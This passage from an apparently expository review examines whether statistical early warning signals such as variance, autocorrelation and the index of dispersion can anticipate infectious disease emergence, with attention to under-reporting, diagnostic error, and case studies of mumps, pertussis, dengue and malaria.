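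If the true index is 10, the measured index is 5.5 when the agency records half of all cases, 1.9 when it records a tenth and 1.09 when it records one in a hundred. Heavy under-reporting therefore makes connected cases look unrelated.

Autocorrelation also falls, because the agency finds some cases and misses others by chance, independently each week. The table applies O'Dea and Drake's formulas to the same example.

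| Share of cases reported | Index of dispersion, R0 = 0.5 | Index of dispersion, R0 = 0.9 | Weekly autocorrelation, R0 = 0.5 | Weekly autocorrelation, R0 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.85 | 9.71 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 1.43 | 5.35 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.87 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Both statistics still rise with R0 at every level of reporting, but when only 1% of cases are reported, the rise is too small to detect in a few years of noisy data.

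When the index is close to 1, the variance is close to the mean and adds almost no information. Southall, Tildesley and Dyson (2020), in *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data*, begin by treating the new cases in a short period as a Poisson count, whose variance equals its mean. The variance then changes only because the mean does, so it rises before emergence and falls before elimination, which a later section covers.

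### Ten statistics under poor reporting

Brett and colleagues tested how much damage real reporting might do. They simulated an infection in a population of one million, with one introduction a week and lasting immunity after recovery. R0 rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 20 years. In the null simulations it stayed at 0, so every case was an introduction. They ran each version 1,000 times for every combination of four settings:

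- The infection lasted 7 or 30 days on average.
- The agency published weekly or monthly totals.
- The reporting probability took 21 values from 1 down to 1/256.
- Reporting errors had one of three levels of clustering.

The last setting allows for reporting errors that come in bursts, for instance when one diagnosis prompts doctors to look for more cases. Brett and colleagues drew the number of reports from a negative binomial distribution with a parameter φ, which controls how much reporting varies, as k does for transmission. At φ = 100 the errors are close to independent. At φ = 0.01, with ten true cases every week and a reporting probability of 0.1, the agency would report nothing in 95.5% of weeks and an average of 22 cases in the others.

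Besides the statistics already introduced, the test included the autocovariance (the autocorrelation before dividing by the variance), the first difference of the variance (its change from one step to the next) and the kurtosis (how heavy a distribution's tails are). "Decay time" is another name for the correlation time. The table summarises the AUCs.

| Statistics | Nearly independent errors (φ = 100) | Extreme clustering (φ = 0.01) |
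|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance | About 1 | Above 0.85 with weekly totals, poor with monthly |
| First difference of the variance | About 1 | About 0.66 with weekly totals, poor with monthly |
| Autocorrelation, autocovariance, decay time | Above 0.77 if the agency records more than a third of cases | Poor |
| Index of dispersion | Good if the agency records more than about 5% of cases | 0.71 in one of the better settings |
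| Coefficient of variation, skewness, kurtosis | Anything from useless to almost perfect | Poor |

They concluded that the first seven statistics in the table, counting the index of dispersion as the seventh, perform well in most realistic settings. They consider φ = 0.01 more severe than is likely for an emerging disease. The index of dispersion performed better at intermediate clustering (φ = 1) than when errors were nearly independent, because clustered reporting makes it respond more strongly to R0.

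The coefficient of variation is an example of how a high AUC can mislead. In theory it stays flat before emergence. When the agency misses most cases, however, most of the variation in the counts comes from chance in reporting, and the coefficient of variation becomes roughly one divided by the square root of the mean. It then falls as cases increase, and Brett and colleagues found that it separated the two sets of simulations perfectly. But it added no information beyond the mean, and it stopped working with monthly totals or clustered errors. An agency would need to know a lot about its own reporting to use this statistic.

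### Weekly or monthly totals?

Reporting periods shorter than the infection weaken the autocorrelation. In the simulations, the three correlation statistics performed poorly when the agency reported a 30-day infection in weekly totals and recorded less than about 6% of cases. Brett and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that successive infections in a chain are less likely to fall into neighbouring reports when the periods are this short.

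A related reason, suggested by O'Dea and Drake's formulas, is that chance affects weekly totals more than monthly ones, because a weekly total captures fewer of the people infected. If an infection lasts 30 days and a tenth of cases are reported, raising R0 from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the autocorrelation from 0.02 to 0.17 in weekly totals, but from 0.06 to 0.44 in 30-day totals.

Brett and colleagues therefore recommend adding up cases over a period longer than the typical time between one case and the next in a chain of infection, and they think the gain is worth having fewer data points. That time is more than a week for measles and pertussis, so weekly totals cover too short a period for the correlation statistics, but they work for influenza. For HIV, the period would have to be so long that these statistics are unlikely to be useful.

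The mean and variance depended much less on the reporting period in the simulations, but the period can still matter in real data. Brett and colleagues took measles reports from California before an outbreak and totalled them over periods of one, two and four weeks. The trend in the variance, measured by Kendall's τ, changed with the period, although the cases were the same.

### How much does the easy null explain?

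Brett and colleagues chose a null model without transmission so that any loss of performance would come from the reporting. They also ran the test with R0 starting at 0.5 in all simulations and staying there in the null ones, and the pattern did not change. The null was still easy to tell apart from emergence, because its R0 was constant, introductions arrived at the same known rate in every simulation, and the reporting probability never changed during a run.

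Under those conditions, the mean is almost certain to work as a signal. Average cases climb in one set of simulations and stay level in the other, and missing nine in ten cases leaves both trends in place. The test shows that the signals still work when surveillance has the same flaws for 20 years, but not whether they work when surveillance improves or deteriorates. Brett and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for introductions. They note that if the rate of introductions were uncertain, the index of dispersion, autocorrelation and decay time might do better than the mean and variance, although those three measures cope less well with missing cases.

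### Better reporting can look like rising transmission

O'Dea and Drake studied what happens when the reporting probability changes over time. They simulated ten years of weekly reports in four scenarios, running each 1,000 times. Introductions arrived once a week and infections lasted a week on average. The table gives the expected values at the start and end, calculated from their formulas.

| Scenario | Share reported | R0 | Mean weekly reports | Weekly autocorrelation | Normalized second factorial moment |
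|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission rises | 50% | 0.5 → 0.9 | 1 → 5 | 0.22 → 0.76 | 1.43 → 1.87 |
| Reporting improves | 10% → 50% | 0.9 | 1 → 5 | 0.44 → 0.76 | 1.87 → 1.87 |
| Both rise | 10% → 50% | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 5 | 0.06 → 0.76 | 1.43 → 1.87 |
| Transmission rises, reporting worsens | 50% → 10% | 0.5 → 0.9 | 1 → 1 | 0.22 → 0.44 | 1.43 → 1.87 |

The mean rises from 1 to 5 in the first two scenarios, but it accelerates when transmission rises and increases at a constant rate when reporting improves. In the last scenario, the mean stays at 1 while R0 rises to 0.9. A health department that cut back contact tracing during those ten years would see nothing unusual in its case counts.

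Better reporting can raise autocorrelation even when transmission doesn't change. If the agency recorded an exact fraction of cases each week, the size of that fraction wouldn't matter, because doubling every count leaves autocorrelation unchanged. But an agency finds some cases and misses others partly by chance, and as reporting improves, that chance accounts for less of the variation. Autocorrelation therefore rises from 0.44 to 0.76 with no change in transmission. The index of dispersion rises too, from 1.87 to 5.35. These two statistics could distinguish a rise in R0 from a rise in introductions, but not from better reporting.

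Brett and colleagues rank the mean and variance as the most robust statistics, while O'Dea and Drake call both poor indicators. Southall, Tildesley and Dyson present these as opposing conclusions, but the apparent disagreement arises because Brett and colleagues held reporting constant during each simulation and O'Dea and Drake let it change.

### Statistics that ignore the reporting rate

The last column of the table shows O'Dea and Drake's preferred statistic. It is the average of x(x − 1), where x is each week's count, divided by the square of the mean count. The product x(x − 1) counts pairs of cases reported in the same week. If the agency records half of all cases, it records both members of a pair a quarter of the time, and the squared mean also falls to a quarter, so the ratio stays the same. For the imaginary town in the first section, the average of x(x − 1) is 6 and the squared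 mean is 4, so the ratio is 1.5.

With a one-year window, estimates from single simulations were so noisy that they varied about five times as much as the whole change the statistic was supposed to reveal. O'Dea and Drake conclude that the statistic cannot reliably signal a rise in transmission when it is calculated from one series. When the estimates were averaged over 1,000 series, though, a cutoff of 1.5 could separate the first half of the simulated decade from the second. Averages over places with somewhat different rates of introduction and recovery worked about as well. Few diseases have 1,000 separate reporting areas, but averaging over 100 similar and independent areas would reduce the noise tenfold, to about half the size of the change.

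The statistic also has two weaknesses that more data would not fix. First, it depends on the rate of introductions. If they fell from one a week to one every two weeks at R0 = 0.5, the statistic would rise from 1.43 to 1.85, almost the same as its value at R0 = 0.9. Second, it is sensitive to R0 only if the agency never counts a case twice. O'Dea and Drake give a second formula for reporting with clustered errors and over-counting. With φ = 1, that formula gives 3.85 at R0 = 0.5 and 3.94 at R0 = 0.9, so the statistic still does not depend on the reporting rate, but it now barely depends on transmission either.

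The rate at which autocorrelation fades with increasing lag is in theory a better signal, because it depends on neither reporting nor introductions. At R0 = 0.9, the autocorrelation at a lag of two weeks is 0.90 times the value at one week, whether the agency records 10% of cases or 50%. The decay time in Brett and colleagues' test lacks this advantage because they calculated it from a single lag. In the second scenario, their formula would give 1.2 weeks at first and 3.7 weeks at the end, although the true value is ten weeks throughout. O'Dea and Drake did not compare several lags in their simulations because the fading rate is harder to estimate that way. At 10% reporting, it requires measuring the small difference between autocorrelations of 0.44 and 0.39.

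Reporting does change in practice. Brett and colleagues point out that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention dropped mumps from its weekly disease report in 2002 because cases had become rare, then restored it after a series of large outbreaks, notably in 2006. Reporting delays have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Counts for recent weeks are always incomplete until late reports arrive, which looks like a sudden fall in reporting in the weeks an early warning depends on.

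Harris, Hay and Drake (2020), in *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya*, argue that reporting on two tea plantations was unlikely to have changed systematically, because the population entitled to use the company hospital stayed the same. The hospital also confirmed cases from blood smears and totalled them monthly, an interval longer than malaria's initial infectious period. Few national records have all of these advantages. Southall and colleagues add that nobody had yet studied how the signals respond when an agency misses more cases in some groups than in others, for example because a disease is milder in one age group.

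### When other diseases enter the count

Doctors can also count people who have a different disease. Measles and rubella both cause fever and a rash, and O'Dea and Drake warned that confusing them might make it harder to separate transmission from reporting. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* tests this with simulated measles in a population of 500,000, using birth and death rates broadly like Ghana's. In 100 series, vaccination coverage at birth dropped to between 60% and 80% after five years, and the effective R rose to 1. In another 100 series, coverage stayed above 92%.

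The study then added other illnesses with similar symptoms. These occurred either at a steady average rate or in rubella-like epidemics, and their average incidence was either equal to that of measles or seven times as high. Every patient took a measles test. If the test is right for 90% of people with measles and 90% of people without it, 100 measles cases and 700 other illnesses produce 90 true positives and 70 false positives. The table shows how far the AUC for the monthly totals was from 0.5. A distance of 0 is no better than chance, and a distance of 0.5 is perfect.

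| Statistic | Perfect test | 90% test, steady background, 7 times measles | 90% test, rubella-like epidemics, equal to measles | 90% test, rubella-like epidemics, 7 times measles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Autocovariance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Index of dispersion | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

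With 100 series in each group, a useless statistic would typically differ from chance by about 0.04, so the small differences between the first two columns mean little. Steady false positives barely matter, because they add a roughly constant number to every month. Large rubella epidemics have their own rises, falls and autocorrelation, which swamp the trend in measles.

Whether a cheap, imperfect test is good enough therefore depends on the country. The study cites estimates that rubella is about nine times as common as measles in Guinea-Bissau, that the two are about equally common in Botswana, and that measles is 20 times as common as rubella in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). A 90% test could ruin the signals in Guinea-Bissau but do little harm in the DRC.

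Even with perfect diagnosis and complete reporting (the first column), the best statistics had an AUC of about 0.70, compared with about 1 in Brett and colleagues' simulations. Telling the two kinds of series apart was harder in this study because R could also rise slowly in the null series. The study also used the statistics to trigger alarms after several high readings in a row. With these perfect data, the best alarm was 72% accurate, where guessing gives 50%, and the study had chosen the alarm settings that gave the highest accuracy on the same simulations.

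### Can social-media posts fill the gap?

If official counts miss many cases, social-media posts about symptoms might reveal them. In *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026) simulated a population of 1,000 people in which only some infections reach a doctor. They also simulated the number of posts about the disease, which had no effect on transmission. They generated 300 series for each kind and strength of random noise.

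Variance worked best on the reported infections. Its AUC was almost perfect when the noise grew in proportion to the number infected. With weak noise of constant size, its AUC was about 0.71, compared with 0.57 for autocorrelation. Variance reached 0.94 at best on unreported infections, which no agency could observe. Both statistics were close to chance on the posts under either kind of noise. When the noise came from individual infections and recoveries, autocorrelation of the posts reached 0.62 and variance 0.56.

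Olajide and colleagues calculated these AUCs by comparing the stretch of each series before R0 reached 1 with an equally long stretch before infections visibly jumped, which usually happened later. A rising signal before R0 = 1 counted as a false alarm, although in most of this literature it would be the correct warning. High AUCs therefore show that variance rises during the delay after R0 crosses 1. With the study's settings, R0 also climbs from 0.11 to 1 in 14.5 days, while a reported infection lasts about 26 days on average, so the fluctuations don't have time to adjust to the current R0.

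The poor result for posts is also weak evidence about real social media. In the model, healthy people post about the disease too, which hides the contribution of the few who are infected. Olajide and colleagues got similar results when only people with reported infections wrote new posts, but they do not report changing how often everyone else liked and shared those posts. They contrast their findings with an earlier model of behaviour and disease by Pananos and collaborators, in which warning signals did detect a decline in vaccine uptake. Opinions about vaccines can change before R does, whereas posts about symptoms appear only after people fall ill.

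## Have the signals worked in real surveillance records?

In several historical records, warning signals rose months or years before an outbreak. Few studies have checked how often the same signals rise when no outbreak follows, and those that did found many false alarms. In real records, unlike in simulations, nobody knows the true value of R or the date when it passed 1, so researchers have to pick a visible event, usually a large outbreak, to stand in for the crossing.

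### A detector trained on simulated infections

Brett and Rohani carried out the broadest test of a single method. Their detector turns a series of case counts into a number between 0 and 1, called the emergence risk, and raises an alarm when the risk passes a threshold. It combines eight statistics: the mean, standard deviation, coefficient of variation, index of dispersion, skewness, kurtosis, and the autocorrelation at lags of one and two steps. The weight of each report halves every 156 weeks (about three years), whereas the usual moving window gives every report inside it the same weight.

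The emergence risk is

D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with s = w₀ + w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w₈θ₈.

Each θ is the current value of one statistic and each w is a fixed weight. The risk is 0.5 when s is 0 and approaches 1 as s grows.

To find the weights, Brett and Rohani ran 10,000 ten-year simulations of an infection. In half of them R0 started below 1 and climbed to exactly 1, and in the other half it wandered with no average trend. The simulations also differed in population size, reporting probability, rate of introductions and starting R0. Brett and Rohani used logistic regression to choose the weights that best separated the two halves. A penalty on large weights pushed the less useful ones towards zero, which made the detector less likely to be fitted to chance patterns in the simulated data. They set the alarm threshold at the value that minimized the sum of the false alarm rate and the missed alarm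 rate.

Brett and Rohani then applied these weights and this threshold to real records without refitting them. This is the study's main strength, because they could not tune the detector to outbreaks they already knew about.

The detector performed modestly on the simulations, with a mean AUC of 0.68 in cross-validation, where each score comes from simulations left out of the fitting. The task was hard, partly because every time point counted equally, including the early years of an emerging infection, when R0 had barely changed. A null infection whose R0 stayed fairly close to 1 could also look more alarming than an emerging infection whose R0 was still far below 1.

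The detector put most of its weight on skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation, and a version with only these three did almost as well. This is surprising because kurtosis and the coefficient of variation were the two worst statistics on their own. Both have negative weights, so the detector responds to an imbalance among the three rather than a rise in all of them. Multiplying every count by the same number changes none of the three, which makes the detector insensitive to population size. However, in earlier simulations by Brett and colleagues, clustered reporting errors affected these statistics the most. The new simulations included random reporting errors. The detector performed less well when reporting, introductions and population size also drifted over time.

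### Mumps in England

England began vaccinating infants against mumps in 1988, and cases fell rapidly. In 2004 and 2005 the disease returned in outbreaks across the country, mainly among people of university age, who were born before infant vaccination began. This fits the honeymoon effect described in the first section, in which the number of susceptible people slowly builds up.

Brett and Rohani applied the detector to laboratory-confirmed cases from 157 local authorities. The national emergence risk passed the threshold around 2000, about four years before the outbreak. An average of 4.6 authorities a week were above the threshold before 2000, rising to 23 a week by the start of 2004. Most of the authorities with an alarm before 2004 later had a large outbreak, defined in the study as more than 92 cases.

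The local results would have been harder for an official to use. For years before the outbreak, four or five authorities would have been on alert in a typical week, yet just before it began about 85% were still below the threshold. Brett and Rohani acknowledge that so many early false positives could tire the system's users. A higher threshold removed most of them but shortened the warning. The original threshold gives equal weight to false alarms and missed warnings, and Brett and Rohani leave health authorities to decide whether that is right for a given disease.

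The emergence risk at the start of 2004 did not predict the size of an outbreak, but authorities with larger outbreaks tended to cross the threshold earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.66 between outbreak size and detection time. Brett and Rohani suggest that places with more susceptible people also had more small clusters beforehand, which gave the detector more data.

The alarm came four years before the outbreak, but the date when R reached 1 is unknown. R may have passed 1 before the alarm, so the English record is only weak evidence that the signals appear while R is still below 1.

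### Pertussis in the United States

Pertussis (whooping cough) declined in most US states until the mid-1970s and then began to return. Brett and Rohani studied monthly reports for 1980–2000 from the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC. They tested whether the detector could distinguish the 37 places where pertussis was resurging from the 12 where it was not. They did not measure lead times, as they had for mumps, because the first large outbreak came at very different times in different states.

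The AUC passed 0.8 around 1992 and levelled off at about 0.9 in the mid-1990s. From 1990 onwards, almost all of the 37 states were above the threshold, as were about four to six of the other 12 (30 to 50%). Roughly 86 to 91% of the alarms were therefore correct, compared with 76% if every state had raised an alarm. If resurgence were rare, the same error rates would produce mostly false alarms.

Some of the false positives have plausible explanations. Delaware and Oklahoma had isolated outbreaks in communities with low vaccination, unconnected to the national trend. Wyoming may have been at the start of a late resurgence.

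The definition of a resurgence is a more serious weakness. Brett and Rohani fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each state's incidence from 1980 to 2000 and called the state resurgent if the line rose significantly. A state on alert in 1990 might already have had ten years of rising cases, and those years helped decide whether the alert counted as correct. The test therefore shows that the detector can recognise a rise already under way, but provides little evidence that it can warn of one in advance.

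Brett and Rohani also tested a much simpler method, fitting the straight line only to the data available at each date. It separated the two groups of states about as accurately as the detector until the mid-1990s, and more accurately after that. They point out that the line was certain to do better eventually, since by 2000 it was being compared with itself. Even so, the pertussis record can't show that the detector provides any information beyond a rising trend in cases. The detector did perform better than the mean incidence and each of its other component statistics.

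They also retrained the detector on the pertussis data to see how well the eight statistics could do. The retrained version performed only slightly better and relied on the same three statistics, so the simulations were a reasonable substitute for real training data. The version trained on simulations raised more alarms of both kinds, perhaps because its simulated populations resembled England more than the United States.

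### Plague and dengue

The other two tests used diseases spread by insects, although the detector had been trained on simulations with the latent and infectious periods of mumps. In Madagascar in 2017, the detector passed its threshold 27 days after the first reported case of bubonic plague and about 30 days before the main outbreak in late September.

This is the least convincing of the four tests. It covers one outbreak with no comparison series, and it applies weights learned from ten-year simulations to a few weeks of daily counts. *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* also cites later research suggesting that the reports of suspected cases were a poor guide to the true size and timing of the epidemic. It is unclear how this affected the alarm.

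Dengue records from Puerto Rico contain more events because the virus has four serotypes (DENV-1 to DENV-4) with separate weekly counts. Infection with one serotype gives lifelong immunity to it and brief protection against the others, so each serotype's R rises as susceptible people accumulate.

| Serotype | Alarm | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DENV-1 | Around 1998 | A small rise in cases |
| DENV-1 | One year ahead | Outbreak of 2009 |
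| DENV-2 | 1998 | A small outbreak |
| DENV-2 | Start of 2004, 18 months before cases took off | Outbreak of 2006 |
| DENV-3 | About 1999 to 2004 | A small outbreak in late 2001, with at most 22 confirmed cases a week |
| DENV-3 | About six months ahead | Much larger outbreak of 2008 |
| DENV-4 | About four months ahead | Outbreak of late 1998 |
| DENV-4 | 2007 | The serotype's return after several years' absence |

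Four of the eight alarms preceded one of the main outbreaks. The DENV-3 alarm that stayed on for about five years would have been hard to act on. The detector also could not have warned of DENV-1's return in 2007, because an absent serotype leaves no cases to analyse. The same limit applies to any infection that arrives from elsewhere already able to spread.

DENV-2 provides some evidence, though from a single outbreak, that the detector can do more than follow a trend. The straight-line method was worse at detecting the 2006 outbreak, even with a lower threshold, and in this case the line was not used to define the correct answer.

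For the other diseases, Brett and Rohani also tried a version that was trained on American pertussis data and used only the three most important statistics. The plague alarm came on the same day, and the national mumps alarm and the dengue alarms moved by less than two months. The alarms therefore do not depend much on the choice of training data. But this check used the same outbreaks as before, so the agreement is not a second test of accuracy.

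### Malaria on two Kenyan tea plantations

Harris and colleagues studied a malaria resurgence with an unusually well-documented cause, the spread of drug resistance. For decades chloroquine had kept malaria low on two tea plantations in Kericho, in the Kenyan highlands. The drug was still fully effective at the end of 1981, but resistant parasites then spread gradually. In April 1993 monthly cases reached two and a half times their previous maximum. Harris and colleagues took that month as the crossing of the threshold and looked for signals in the 11 years before it.

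Harris and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ for ten statistics in a moving window of 40 months. They obtained p-values from 10,000 shuffled versions of the monthly counts and recalculated them for every month from April 1985. The table shows the results for six of the statistics.

| Statistic | τ in April 1993 | p-value in April 1993 | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First difference of variance | 0.46 | 0.153 | Low p-value about 65 months ahead, which soon rose again |
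| Autocorrelation | 0.74 | 0.064 | p-value dropped sharply 24 months ahead |
| Decay time | 0.74 | 0.033 | p-value dropped sharply 24 months ahead |
| Autocovariance | 0.89 | 0.008 | Below 0.05 from 15 months ahead |
| Variance | 0.79 | 0.039 | Below 0.05 from 4 months ahead |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.157 | None |

Southall and colleagues summarise the study as finding 24 months of warning from autocorrelation and six from variance, but Harris and colleagues give four months for variance. The autocorrelation result is also less secure than a two-year lead suggests, since its p-value was back above 0.05 by the month of the outbreak. The first difference of variance gave an alarm more than five years early, but the signal then faded.

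This method easily produces trends. The mean rose at practically every step (τ = 1.00), but about 16% of the shuffled series, with their overlapping windows, rose just as steadily. The p-values for autocorrelation and related statistics are too low, because shuffling removes the usual similarity between consecutive months.

The method's false alarm rate is still unknown. However, the hospital's data go back to 1965, and the 17 years in which chloroquine still worked could serve as a rough comparison. Harris and colleagues call for research on detection thresholds and on how to correct for testing several related statistics at once.

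Other research on malaria in the area makes it harder to attribute the signals to a single slow cause. Harris and colleagues describe the plantations as a nearly closed system with little immigration. *Meteorologic Influences on Plasmodium falciparum Malaria in the Highland Tea Estates* also considers chloroquine resistance the probable main cause, but it notes that some workers travelled to the Lake Victoria region and returned carrying parasites. More travel would mean more introductions, which can raise the variance without any change in R. The same study found that the share of malaria patients who died rose from 1.3% in the 1960s to 6% in the 1990s, and it lists greater severity as a possible reason for the increase in hospital admissions. If resistance sent a larger proportion of infected workers to hospital, reporting improved at the same time as transmission rose. Better reporting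 can raise both variance and autocorrelation, as the previous section showed.

It is also uncertain whether R was below 1 until 1993. According to *Malaria in Kenya's Western Highlands*, malaria had been continuously present in Kericho for more than 60 years. Malaria that persists at a low level could come from repeated introductions, as the theory requires, or from local transmission that was already sustaining itself in some seasons.

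### When detrending changes the answer

Southall and colleagues used US pertussis data to show what an analyst faces without a ready-made detector. They chose Vermont, which had the highest burden between 1992 and 2007, and Mississippi, which had the lowest. They calculated the variance, coefficient of variation and autocorrelation after Gaussian detrending and again after spatial detrending, which here meant subtracting the average across the states.

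In Vermont, the two methods agreed. Variance rose for most settings, the coefficient of variation fell slightly and autocorrelation gave mixed results, which Southall and colleagues consider broadly consistent with emergence. But variance rose only with moving windows between 15% and 55% of the length of the record. With longer windows, τ was close to −1 instead of 1. Variance also climbed only until about 2003 and then fell, so an analysis of just the last four years would have found a slight decline. Vermont had a statewide outbreak in 1996, early in the period, so the rise in variance partly reflected outbreaks that had already happened.

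In Mississippi, the results depended on the detrending method. For variance, τ was at least 0.75 with spatial detrending and about 0.25 with Gaussian detrending. With spatial detrending, all three statistics rose, which might suggest that pertussis was heading for elimination, because the coefficient of variation is expected to rise before elimination but not before emergence. With Gaussian detrending, the coefficient of variation was flat or fell and the other two statistics were flat or rose slightly, which would suggest emergence. Southall and colleagues conclude that the analysis does not support any judgement about Mississippi.

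A likely reason is that pertussis levels varied too much between American states for spatial detrending to work well. If a state has hardly any cases, subtracting the national average leaves little except that average with its sign reversed. Rising variance in Mississippi could then reflect larger outbreaks in other states. Southall and colleagues suggest grouping states with similar pertussis or vaccination rates, but they did not test this.

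Reporting frequency mattered much less. When Southall and colleagues combined the monthly reports into longer and longer periods, the trends in variance and the coefficient of variation hardly changed in either state.

### One method across many diseases

A 2025 preprint, *Early warning signals of emerging infectious diseases*, is much broader than any of these case studies, applying 19 statistics to 184 time series from 134 regions, with 390 outbreaks of 31 diseases. It combines the statistics with time-to-event analysis to estimate when an outbreak will occur. The most accurate statistics together gave an average lead time of 18 to 21 days. Lead times were longer for infections with long incubation periods and in regions that scored higher on the human development index, which includes income and life expectancy.

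The preprint's abstract describes the warnings as reliable but does not give a false alarm rate. The lead times also do not show whether the alarms came before R passed 1. If each generation of cases takes a week and R is already 1.5, cases more than triple in three weeks. An alarm three weeks before the official start of an outbreak could therefore be a response to early growth above the threshold.

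### What is a success in hindsight worth?

Most of these records may be affected by the selection bias described earlier, because researchers chose them knowing that an outbreak had occurred. In Kericho, researchers also used that knowledge to set the start and end of the period they analysed. Brett and Rohani's detector avoids part of this problem because they derived its weights and threshold from simulations, but they still chose diseases known to have returned.

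A single success is weak evidence if alarms are frequent. In the states without a pertussis resurgence, the detector was above its threshold 30 to 50% of the time. If it behaved the same way elsewhere, there would be about a 40% chance that the alarm was already on when an outbreak came without any rise in R. One alarm before one plague outbreak, for example, could easily have been luck. The local mumps results are better evidence because they include places with small outbreaks, where the detector was above its threshold much less often.

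*The potential of resilience indicators* reviewed 37 studies of real and simulated epidemics, 36 of which reported significant signs of critical slowing down. Only one study reported a false positive rate, and only ten reported a lead time. According to the review, journals may be less likely to publish failures, which would make the signals look better than they are.

Experiments can supply the comparison that historical records lack. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025) warmed some experimental populations until an infection spread through them and kept others too cool for an epidemic. Warning signals were nearly as common in the cool populations as in the warmed ones. If the researchers had looked only at the populations with epidemics, they could have reported that the signals worked. The experiment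 tested one laboratory system and one cause of emergence, so it does not show that the signals fail everywhere.

### Has a health agency used them in real time?

There seems to be no published trial in which a health agency ran a critical-slowing-down detector on incoming data and recorded its alarms before the outcome was known. In 2021 Southall and colleagues described Brett and Rohani's method as a possible surveillance system, but still considered how to use such signals in decisions an open question.

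Other kinds of early warning have reached that stage. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* describes a system that monitored all 50 US states from August 2024 through the following winter, looking for anomalies in reports of influenza-like illness and in hospital admissions for influenza and respiratory syncytial virus. It detected 98% of outbreak onsets, about five weeks ahead on average, and more than 82% of its alarms were correct.

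A detector for slow emergence could not be expected to match those figures. Influenza returns almost every winter, so the main uncertainty is when it will start, and a single season across 50 states provides dozens of outbreaks for testing a detector. Mumps returned to England only once in the period Brett and Rohani studied, and an agency that received their national alarm in 2000 would have waited four years to learn whether it was right.

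## Why do the signals fail when R rises quickly?

Early warning signals reflect the current value of R only if the number of infected people has time to adjust as R changes. The theory therefore assumes a separation of timescales, meaning that R changes much more slowly than infections come and go. Mumps in England fits this assumption fairly well, because susceptible people accumulated there over many years. COVID-19 in 2020 does not, because R rose too quickly. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, found that R in the median European country took only six weeks to climb from its lowest point after the first wave to its highest point in the second.

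### How slow is slow enough?

In the birth-death-immigration process, a disturbance takes 1/((1 − R0)γ) weeks to shrink to 37% of its size. If R0 rises by b a week, it will reach 1 in (1 − R0)/b weeks. The fluctuations can follow R0 only while the recovery time is much shorter than the time left. As R0 rises, the recovery time grows and the time left shrinks, until they are equal at

1 − R0 = √(b/γ).

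The assumption therefore always fails just before the threshold, however slowly R0 rises. Suppose infections last a week on average and R0 rises steadily from 0 to 2 over ten years. The two times are equal at R0 = 0.94, 16 weeks before the crossing. If the same rise takes one year, they are equal at R0 = 0.80, five weeks before the crossing.

### What speed does to the signals

Brett and colleagues describe three effects of the speed at which R0 rises in their 2017 simulations. One is that the number infected lags behind the level that matches the current R0, because long chains of infection take time to develop. The table shows this lag with one introduction a week, calculated from the equations of the birth-death-immigration process.

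| Time for R0 to rise from 0 to 2 | Mean number infected at R0 = 0.9 | Variance at R0 = 0.9 | Mean number infected at R0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| So long that there is no lag | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 10 years | 7.9 | 64 | 20 |
| 1 year | 4.4 | 21 | 6.4 |

An analyst who saw a variance of 21 and applied the usual formula would conclude that R0 was 0.78, when it was really 0.9.

The moving window adds a further delay, because it includes data from when R0 was lower. In the ten-year rise, R0 changes by 0.38 within a 100-week window, so in a window that ends as R0 reaches 1, R0 is 0.62 at the start and 0.81 at the midpoint. Even if infections responded to R0 without any lag, the index of dispersion would be only 2.6 at the start of that window and 5.2 at the midpoint. Mixing data from different values of R0 can also raise a signal, because a mean that rises within the window adds to the variance.

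The remaining problem is a shortage of data. During the ten-year rise, R0 spends only one year between 0.8 and 1, and the 52 weekly readings from that year contain only as much information as two or three independent ones. In one of Brett and colleagues' simulations, prevalence dropped by chance just before R0 reached 1, and most of the signals failed.

A longer window smooths out chance fluctuations but combines data from more values of R0, and no window removes the lag in the infections themselves. Brett and colleagues found that every signal except the coefficient of variation responded clearly as long as R0 took more than ten years to rise from 0 to 2, over 500 times the length of an infection. The likelihood test described earlier, by contrast, works better when R0 rises faster.

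### A jump leaves no trace beforehand

A fast drift in R weakens the signals, but a sudden jump produces none. Suppose that R is 0.6 until the end of March and 1.5 from 1 April. The case counts up to 31 March have the same distribution as they would if R were going to stay at 0.6, so no statistic calculated from them can predict the jump, even with daily reports and perfect diagnosis. R can jump when a government lifts all its restrictions at once, or when a more transmissible virus arrives, such as a new variant or a reassortant, which forms when two influenza viruses infect the same cell and exchange genes.

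Any warning of a jump in R has to come from other information. For example, the date when restrictions end is usually public, and the value of R before they began gives some idea of what will follow.

A new variant can make the average R rise smoothly even though neither variant is approaching the threshold. Suppose that 990 cases of an old variant have an R of 0.8 and ten cases of a new one have an R of 1.4. Seven generations later, there are about 208 cases of the old variant and 105 of the new one. The total has fallen from 1,000 to 313, while the average R has risen from 0.81 to 1. The new variant was above the threshold from its first case. Total case counts would have looked reassuring throughout, but genetic sequencing could have shown the new variant growing while the old one declined.

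*Phylogenomic early warning signals for SARS-CoV-2 epidemic waves* looked for warnings in family trees built from virus genomes in the United Kingdom. One of its best methods gave a signal 5.4 days before a wave began on average, but individual signals ranged from 20 days early to seven days late. The study tried 1.38 million combinations of settings, and only 3% produced a valid signal for all seven waves. The best of so many combinations would probably do less well on an eighth wave.

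### The second COVID-19 wave in Europe

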